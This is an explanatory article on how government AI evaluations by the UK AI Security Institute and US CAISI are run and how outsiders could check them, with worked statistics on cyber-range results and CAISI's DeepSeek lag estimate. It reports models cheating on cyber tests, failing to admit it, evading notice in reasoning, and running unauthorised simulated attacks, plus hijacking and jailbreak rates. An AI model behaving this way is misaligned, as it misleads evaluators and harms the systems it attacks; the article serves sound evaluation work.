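# Independent review of government AI safety evaluations

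## Who tests AI models for governments, and what it means to check their reports

Several governments run public bodies that test advanced AI models and report on what the models can do and what harm they might cause. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff measure, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network or how much it helps a beginner with dangerous chemistry, often before the developer releases it. An independent review of one of these reports is an examination by people who did not produce it, do not answer to those who did, and reach their own conclusions.

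### AISI, CAISI and their access to models

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month of its AI summit at Bletchley Park, and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which places it under ministers. In November 2026, its directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The government also funds AISI, and promised another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

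CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI and, according to the innovation-policy non-profit SSTI, changed its priorities to make it industry's main point of contact in the government. It later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions the order. The evaluations the center published in 2025 carry the name CAISI.

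On paper, CAISI answers to the head of NIST and the Commerce Secretary, but the practice may differ. In November 2026, two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The story, which appeared in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, also put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and noted that the centre had no permanent director.

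Both bodies get access to unreleased models mainly through voluntary agreements with the developers. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024 under its original name. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary.

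AISI's access depends on goodwill, and the developer isn't the only party that can withdraw it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, although AISI had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. AISI regained its access after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write. Which models have a British government report therefore depends partly on who agreed to what. The terms are also hard for outsiders to see. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

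### One evaluation from start to finish

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published before it took its current name, describes how such a test runs. AISI may have changed some details since, but anyone who runs these tests makes much the same sequence of decisions, and each decision can change the result.

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around it, so the same model exists in several forms. AISI wanted a "helpful only" version, without the training to refuse, to see what the model is capable of, and the release version to see what a member of the public could get out of it. It also wanted the means to switch the safeguards off.

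The version of a model that a government tests can differ greatly from the one released to the public. In December 2026, AISI published a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's most advanced cyber challenge in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's article *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one came with tighter safeguards. These statements can both be true, since the five-hour figure does not describe the product on sale.

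Evaluators cannot ask a model to carry out a real attack on a power grid, so they use stand-in tasks and then have to show that performance on those tasks reflects the real danger. A common format is "capture the flag", where the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. AISI found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others, and the average score depends on the mix of tasks.

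Evaluators don't always write the tasks themselves. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI and released in October 2026. DualChem is a held-out benchmark, meaning Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. This also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are good.

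Test results also depend on the tools and prompts that evaluators give a model. Evaluators wrap the model in software, called a "scaffold", that lets it run programs, search files or retry after an error, and they try different prompts to get its best work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged that it was far from being able to claim that it had got as much from a model as a determined attacker might, so its tests may understate what a model can do. Results come out too high if staff tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later score, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing. Comparisons between models can also mislead, because the model that receives more of this effort will tend to look better.

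The computing budget can determine whether the same model passes or fails the same task. The GPT-6.2 Astra run cost about $50 in tokens, the units of text by which developers charge. With a $25 cap, the run would have stopped before the end and AISI would have recorded a failure.

Testers are usually short of time during the run. AISI described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, and only a worrying or surprising result leads to slower work, in which experts probe the model by hand for up to several weeks. If the automated tests miss a capability, experts may therefore never look for it, a problem AISI listed as an open scientific question. Too little repetition is another weakness, since a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and AISI's experts usually tried each scenario only once.

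Scoring is easy when there is a flag to find. For open-ended answers, AISI uses another language model as the grader, gives it marking schemes written by experts, and calibrates it against human scores. A stricter marking scheme lowers every figure in the report. Scores also depend on what evaluators check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist whom the Associated Press interviewed for its story on CAISI, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. If evaluators check only the final booking, they can pass an agent that made a huge mistake on the way. A claim that a model is "as good as an expert" depends on which experts took part, how long they had and whether they could use the internet.

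The last step is the report. AISI drafts much of it before receiving the model, including the methods and the kind of headline claim it expects to make, and its research directors and outside advisers comment on the draft. This helps prevent AISI from picking a flattering result afterwards, but it isn't independent review, because the people commenting help to make the report. The early draft also doesn't cover the final prompts and settings, which staff can only tune once they have the model. AISI has said it wants companies to trust its results "without revealing our full testing methodology", which is understandable but gives a later reviewer less to check.

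### Five kinds of check

Government bodies that test AI models are usually discussed as a check on others. The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that third-party evaluators provide independent verification of companies' claims. An article for the Center for European Policy Analysis argued that governments will need an independent appraisal when the next AI crisis comes, and that London is for now the best place to get one. This leaves the question of who checks the government bodies themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) comes close to this question by proposing an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, but the proposal concerns private auditors of AI companies. The question became a practical one for AISI in July 2026, when it announced a review after an incident of its own.

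Reviewers can check a government evaluation report in five ways, which a hypothetical example helps to distinguish. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 12 of 20 hacking tasks and describes the model as being as capable as a trained professional.

- Close reading uses the published report alone. A careful reader might notice that the professionals in the comparison had one hour for each task while the model had a day.
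- Reproduction means reaching the report's figures again from its own data and methods. The reviewer obtains the transcripts (the full record of the model's instructions, output and actions in each run), applies the evaluator's scoring rules and counts 12 solved tasks, or perhaps 11.
- Replication means running the test again, or a comparable one, to see whether the finding holds. Another team gives the model the same 20 tasks, or 20 similar ones, and sees whether it again solves about 12.
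- In an investigation with inside access, the reviewer works within the organisation, interviews staff and reads material that never reached the report. That is how someone could learn that the evaluator ran the whole test three times and published the best run.
- A public audit is an examination by a body with public authority over the evaluator, such as a parliamentary committee or a national audit office. Auditors might ask who approved the report and whether the evaluator followed its own rules. They would be unlikely to re-score a hacking task.

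How much an outsider can check depends heavily on the model. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer, if at all, and the version the government evaluator tested may never have been available to them.

None of the five can replace all the others. A recount of the solved tasks will still give 12 even if the tasks are a poor measure of hacking skill. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes confirmation from robustness in its report on third-party assessments. To confirm an assessment, outsiders rerun the tests, examine the design, or trace the reasoning from results to conclusions. To test its robustness, they examine the same claim with their own methods instead of the original ones. In the invented case, confirmation would again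 give 12 out of 20. A robustness check might test the model on a realistic company network, which could show that the claim about trained professionals is false even though every number in the report is correct.

The Forum also says that a rerun is difficult because the reviewer needs a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the marking schemes, and that even with these, randomness in the model's outputs will shift the figures somewhat.

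The Forum wrote all this for assessments of companies, where the developer owns the model, brings in the assessor, and can grant whatever access it likes. An important difference is that a government evaluator does not own the models it tests. AISI could give a reviewer access to its scoring rules and staff, but the reviewer would normally also need OpenAI's consent to access an unreleased OpenAI model.

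### What independence requires

A reviewer's independence depends on who pays them, who appoints them, who decides what they examine and who decides what gets published. Brundage and colleagues address all four questions in their proposals for company auditors. The same questions apply to anyone who reviews AISI or CAISI, and to the two institutes themselves.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which the audited company pays. Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so both do well on financial independence from developers. A reviewer of AISI may be less independent, because AISI awards research grants and an academic who examines its work may also be hoping for one.

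Appointment covers who picks the reviewer and who can remove them. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. Cooling-off periods are relevant to AISI, which recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. At CAISI, the concern is political. According to the Associated Press, its new director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the successor resigned after a few months.

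Control of scope means that reviewers choose their own questions and can investigate any problems they find. CAISI's position is awkward here because its focus areas, listed in a March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026), include supporting the adoption of US AI abroad and tracking competition with China. These aims give it an interest in how Chinese models score. That doesn't make any of its figures wrong, but it is a good reason for somebody else to run the tests.

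An otherwise sound review can still fail at publication. The reviewed body often has the right to remove material before the review comes out, which is reasonable when the text could help someone build a weapon. Brundage and colleagues would let the audited company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A reviewer should at least be free to say that something is missing and whether it changes the verdict. The government evaluators don't fully control their own publications either. According to the La Nación text, CAISI stopped making its reports public, and Congress began to ask why in August 2026.

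### METR

METR, a US non-profit in Berkeley, California, is the outside organisation that comes up most often in this field. It evaluates AI models and investigates incidents involving AI agents. It mainly studies how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, including harmful ones, and it has run risk assessments inside several of the large developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a proper investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour needs the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

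METR has the skills to review a government evaluator, but it also has ties to government evaluators. According to The Decoder, it works with AISI, belongs to NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium and gives technical support to the European AI Office. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists three authors affiliated with METR, so some of the thinking about what makes a reviewer independent comes from a likely reviewer.

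This kind of working relationship doesn't disqualify METR under the definition of independent review, since METR does not answer to AISI. It would still need to be disclosed, because METR could lose a partner over a critical report. A reviewer from outside the field wouldn't have that concern, but might well not know which transcripts to ask for. The Frontier Model Forum observes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and those that can have mostly worked with the developers, the government evaluators or both.

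## Closed models: what a reader can check from the published report alone

Reading the published report closely is the cheapest way to check a government evaluation, and for many closed models it is the only way open to the public. In April 2026, most outsiders could not run Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available when AISI published its results (Willison, 2026), but they didn't have AISI's test.

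In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed all the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, because sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating them. A review of public evidence can compare AISI's figures with those from other sources. Any further checks depend on what AISI publishes.

### What AISI discloses

AISI measures cyber skill with short capture-the-flag tasks and with "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks where a model has to chain many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates a network with industrial control equipment. A third, harder range, Zero Energy, followed in December 2026.

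The table below covers the range tests of three models. The first column draws on AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April, and the second on AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May. The third draws on two press accounts of AISI's December technical report: Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI has published more about GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra than these sources contain, so "not stated" in the last two columns doesn't prove that AISI withheld the information.

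| | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | GPT-5.5 (May) | GPT-6 Astra (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name only, no version identifier | Name only | Safeguards off, no version identifier |
| Prompts | Not stated | Not stated | Objective described, wording not stated |
| Number of runs | 10 on The Last Ones, not stated for Cooling Tower | 10 on The Last Ones | 12 started, 11 finished |
| Computing budget | Up to 100 million tokens a run | Up to 100 million tokens a run | Median cost of $429 per solve, cap not stated |
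| Scoring rule | Steps completed out of 32, criteria for a step not stated | Same | Recovery of one administrator credential |
| Excluded runs | None mentioned | None mentioned | One, after an infrastructure fault |
| Transcripts | None in the post | None in the post | Not stated |
| Uncertainty | Range from worst run to best | Same, plus 95% bands for a separate set of tasks | Not stated |

AISI is fairly open about run counts and budgets, but its published reports leave out the prompts and transcripts, which a reader would need to judge whether the test was fair.

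Other gaps look like oversights. AISI's April post, for instance, doesn't give the number of capture-the-flag tasks, although its July post on open-weight models does (70 tasks, with five attempts at each). A reader can sometimes fill such a gap with arithmetic. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's pass rates on expert-level tasks for four models: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. All four match a whole number of successes out of 105, which would be 21 tasks with five runs each. If that guess is right, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by only three successes, 75 to 72.

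The same figures also disagree with AISI's other posts. AISI's April post gives Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level tasks, while Digital Watch reports 68.6%. For GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, Digital Watch reports 2 successes in 10 attempts, while AISI's May post reports 3. The differences could have innocent explanations, such as fresh runs, a changed set of tasks or a corrected score. AISI doesn't explain the GPT-5.5 figure in the May post, and a reader can't find out which explanation is right. AISI could easily fix this by publishing a dated list of changes. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published with that model, has one at the top.

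The December test is a better example of disclosure. AISI reported that a mistake in the network setup had let the models start further inside than it intended, which weakens its headline result. It also reported that no security team was watching the network, and that it had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. The excluded run makes little difference, because GPT-6 Astra would have scored 11 out of 12 instead of 11 out of 11 if AISI had counted it as a failure.

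A careful reader can also correct the press coverage. The widely reported solve by GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours and cost $50, but the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security.

### Three out of ten, then six out of ten

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of its 10 attempts in April. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model, provided by Anthropic, finished in 6 of 10. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that the model became twice as good.

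Ten attempts are too few to support that. Each version's true success rate is the share of attempts that would succeed if AISI could run the test forever. The exact 95% interval contains the true rates that are reasonably consistent with the observed result. If the April version's true rate were 7%, it would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding in three or more of ten attempts. If the rate were 65%, the chance of three or fewer successes would also be about 1 in 40. The April result therefore fits any true rate from about 7% to 65%, and the same calculation for the May result gives about 26% to 88%.

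The two intervals overlap heavily, but that alone doesn't show whether the versions differ. Fisher's exact test compares the results directly. Together the versions won 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would split those nine wins at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. These runs alone therefore don't establish an improvement, though they don't count against one either.

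Other published evidence points towards a real improvement. AISI wrote that the newer version had stronger cyber results and finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never finished it. But AISI didn't state how many attempts the earlier version made. If it also made ten, a split of three successes to none would still come up by chance about 21% of the time. The earlier version had also got stuck in the office part of the Cooling Tower network, before it reached the industrial equipment, so the newer version may only have got past one obstacle.

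The most useful evidence would be the number of steps completed in each run. Runs that stop at step 5 and step 31 both count as failures, although they are very different evidence of the model's ability. The April version averaged 22 of 32 steps. AISI's May post plots the newer version's average against tokens spent, with a shaded band from the worst run to the best. That band shows how much the runs varied, not the uncertainty in the average. With all twenty step counts, ten for each version, a reader could compare the versions using a much more sensitive test, and it is hard to see how publishing the counts could do harm.

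The same arithmetic sometimes supports AISI's findings. In September, AISI published a test of how often models launch unauthorised attacks inside a simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Those percentages would match 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If AISI ran each model 48 times, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

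But a reader can't determine from the statistics whether AISI classified those runs correctly. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. It is a judgement call whether an attack after such a reply is "unauthorised". AISI also said its main limitation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A reader would need the transcripts to assess either issue.

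### Cheating, and what it does to a score

Transcripts matter even more when a model can get the right answer by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported that every model the institute had checked for cheating had tried it. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of the task, or breaks an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Typical cases are looking up the solution online and attacking a system that isn't the target. The post's summary refers to "all of our capability evaluations", but the data come from cyber tests, and AISI's blog index uses the narrower wording.

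AISI looked for cheating by having another language model read the full record of each run and label both the run and the individual actions in it. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They also estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on examples that people had found by hand. The monitor misses some cheating, so AISI treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds.

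The analysis covered five models, with 475 runs for each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*, an automated news summary, gives 7.8% for Mythos Preview. At 475 runs per model, these rates come to roughly 67, 60 and 37 runs. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

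Many of these cheating attempts fail, but one that succeeds unnoticed is counted as a solved task and raises the score. If 100 runs produce 60 apparent successes, 10 of them by cheating, the score is 60% when nobody notices. It falls to 50% if the evaluator marks the ten as failures, or to 56% (50 out of 90) if the evaluator excludes them. AISI doesn't state in the July post which of the two corrections it applies.

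AISI says its staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the published results. I think outsiders should take this assurance seriously, since AISI raised the problem itself and has been frank about the limits of its methods. But they can't test it, because a solved task looks the same in a results table whether or not the model cheated, and statistical analysis of the scores can't distinguish the two cases.

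Readers can't rely on asking the model about cheating either. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. To check for cheating, a reader would need the record of what the model did, which outsiders don't have.

CAISI has gone a little further here. NIST published examples of cheating that CAISI found in logs of its past evaluations, with transcript excerpts. People had confirmed each successful case before publication. A reader can look at an excerpt and disagree with the label, but the excerpts don't help the reader find cases that CAISI missed.

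### Reasons to withhold, and partial remedies

Security is the most obvious reason to keep this material private. Transcripts from Zero Energy would show models inventing attack techniques and building tools for them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private company that runs its own cyber tests, leaves out technical details because some of the vulnerabilities the model found may still exist in real systems. That is a good reason to cut the working parts of an attack from a transcript, but not to withhold a table that lists each run's outcome, the steps completed, the tokens used and whether anyone suspected cheating.

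Sample transcripts with the dangerous parts removed would let a reader see how AISI applies its rules. But AISI would choose the samples, and a reviewer who picks them at random learns much more. If undetected cheating affected 5% of a large set of runs, a reviewer who read 20 random transcripts would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one case, though they would still have to recognise it. With 60 transcripts, the chance would be about 95%.

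The second reason is the developer's confidentiality, since a transcript may reveal how a model reasons. Developers guard this so closely that AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A sensible compromise is to remove the reasoning from transcripts and keep the actions. This loses fairly little evidence of cheating, because the models often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Confidentiality can't explain missing run counts or scoring rules, because those belong to AISI.

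Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them or a model can look up the answers online. CAISI also keeps some of its benchmarks private. Losing a test is a setback for evaluators. According to TRT Haber, AISI had planned to use Zero Energy for several months, but the Astra models beat it at the first attempt.

This reason weakens as a test ages. By May, Mythos Preview had finished both of AISI's older ranges, and AISI had already written that ranges without defences would soon no longer distinguish between the strongest models. AISI could publish The Last Ones in full once it retires the range. It may not want to do that yet, because it still uses these ranges to measure how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In the meantime, it could publish more about each task without giving away the answer. The joint report on OpenAI's o1 model by US AISI and UK AISI (2024)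 had a section of per-task results and another on how UK AISI scored its agents.

Supervised access addresses all three objections better than publication does. A reviewer reads the complete transcripts on AISI's own systems, takes no copies away and publishes a verdict. The developer might attach conditions. Before releasing Astra, for example, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to its outside testers. The reviewer's independence matters a great deal, because the public would have to trust the reviewer and could not check the transcripts itself. METR's reviews of AI companies show how such access works.

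### What Inspect and Transect let outsiders repeat

AISI gives away much of its software. Inspect, released in April 2024, is a framework for testing language models. It handles prompts, tool use, multi-turn conversations, and grading by another model. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains dozens of ready-made tests. In June 2026, AISI also released parts of the engineering behind its own evaluations.

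With these, an outsider can run a public test on GPT-5.5 using the same kind of software as AISI, and can check that software for bugs. Checking is useful because a fault in the shared code could affect many results at once. But the outsider can't reproduce AISI's results without AISI's tasks, prompts and version of the model, which they still lack.

AISI also published optstop, a tool that keeps running a test only where the results are not yet precise enough. Outsiders can use it on their own tests. AISI could use it to decide whether ten attempts at a range are enough, although each extra attempt costs far more than an extra run of a short task.

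Transect, a tool from October 2026, helps evaluators follow what an agent did in a transcript, pick out the parts that need a closer look and check their interpretation against the record. Inspect Scout, an older AISI tool, also analyses transcripts. These tools would be a great help to a reviewer, because a run can be up to 100 million tokens long, too much for anyone to read from start to finish. For now, outsiders can use them on transcripts from their own tests, but they would need AISI's ten transcripts to check the result of 3 out of 10 for Mythos Preview.

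## Open-weight models: testing the US government's DeepSeek findings again

Government evaluations of open-weight models are easier to check because outsiders can test the same model. Since September 2025, CAISI has published evaluations of open-weight models from three Chinese developers. Its best-known finding is that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models.

Nobody appears to have published a re-run of the US government's DeepSeek tests. Several groups have instead used their own tests to measure how far open models are behind closed ones. Their estimates range from about three to ten months, mostly because the groups use different tests and define "behind" differently.

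### The 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi K2

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek compared three of the company's models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with academic institutions and other federal agencies. The best US model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model tested, on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's official summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

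The lead was largest in cyber security and software engineering, where the best US model solved "over 20% more tasks". In scores that CAISI published in December 2025, the best US model led DeepSeek V3.1 by at least 30 points on two cyber tests. It led by about 12 points (66.7% against 54.8%) on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in open-source software, and by about one point on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That description fits the cyber scores much better than the knowledge scores.

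CAISI found larger differences in security. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow such instructions. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. NIST's summary doesn't give the rates behind the 12-fold figure, so readers can't tell whether they were, for example, 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%.

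The security figures describe DeepSeek's downloadable models, not its online service. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines. A company can add filters to its own service, and CAISI has since warned that tests of a developer's service may give different results, especially on security.

CAISI had to write its own censorship test. It asked the models 190 questions in English and Chinese, according to the security news site iHLS. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. CAISI also found that one US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar work. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini.

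In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, a set of competition maths problems, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%.

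In the Kimi evaluation, the censorship result also depended heavily on language. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September and warned that the two reports' scores were not directly comparable. The scores therefore don't show whether Chinese models became more or less censored that autumn.

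CAISI later searched its logs for cheating and found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a Cybench solution online, and none for R1 or R1-0528, according to NIST. This could have inflated GPT-5's score, but not by enough to explain its 33.5-point lead over V3.1. Cybench has 40 tasks, so three false successes in a single pass would add 7.5 points.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. The table leaves out a fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI used to compare costs.

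| Benchmark and domain | Open to outsiders | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
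| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | Yes | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro did slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and was one point behind on a fifth. It fell well behind on three: CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard hacking challenges; PortBench, where a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language; and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

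DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released about two months before V4 Pro. CAISI concluded instead that it performed like GPT-5, released about eight months before it. Honest evaluators could reach either conclusion by choosing different rows of the table.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI combines the benchmarks with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. CAISI treats the AI models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. A common form of the theory gives the chance that a student answers a question correctly as

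P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the student's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. Discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A student one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% of the time if a = 2, so a question with a higher a separates strong students from weak ones more clearly.

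CAISI fixes a at 1 for every task, and explains that this version is simple and predicts well. However, the formula then treats all tasks as equally informative, so a faulty task that strong models fail as often as weak ones affects the result as much as a good one.

For the V4 Pro report, CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including the nine above and some older ones. Fitting means finding the model abilities and task difficulties that best match the recorded successes and failures. CAISI gave equal weight to each of the five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. Models don't all need to be tested on the same benchmarks, because the tasks they share put them on a common scale.

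CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale similar to chess ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a 95% margin of error of just under 30 points. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro makes its odds of solving a task about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

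The last step converts the gap in points into a lag in months. CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and draws a straight line through each country's frontier models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese developer, describes these lines more fully. A model counts as frontier if it scored higher than every earlier model from its country, and the lines start with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart, or how much earlier the US models reached the Chinese model's level.

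The lag is sensitive to both the size of the gap and the speed of the frontier, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the frontier rises 15 points a year on some index and a new model is 10 points below it, the lag is 10/15 of a year, or 8 months. If the gap could be wrong by 2 points either way, the lag could be anything from 6.4 to 9.6 months. With the same 10-point gap, the lag is 10 months if the frontier rises 12 points a year and less than 7 months if it rises 18.

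CAISI gives no margin of error for its eight-month estimate, but a reader can estimate part of it. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's release dates. If GPT-5 scores about 800, as its similarity to V4 Pro implies, the US frontier rose by about 54 points a month in that time. A 28-point margin on V4 Pro's score would then correspond to only about half a month.

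That margin may account for less uncertainty than it seems to. NIST distinguishes between a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is harder to estimate because the model might have scored better on a different set of questions. CAISI doesn't state which of the two its margin describes, and neither would account for the decision to test abstract reasoning.

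The formula also describes a model's ability with a single number, so Opus 4.6, if its ability is higher, should have the better chance on every task. Yet V4 Pro, rated 199 points lower, scored higher on four benchmarks. The margins were five points or less, so some may be noise. Even so, V4 Pro looks close to Opus 4.6 in maths and science and clearly behind it elsewhere, and the "eight months" figure is an average of the two.

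### Objections to the eight months

Some critics suspect CAISI of bias. The news site The Decoder suggested in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also pointed to an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, on which the gap between US and Chinese models looks roughly constant instead of growing. The suspicion is reasonable, since President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and the Commerce Secretary celebrated the first results.

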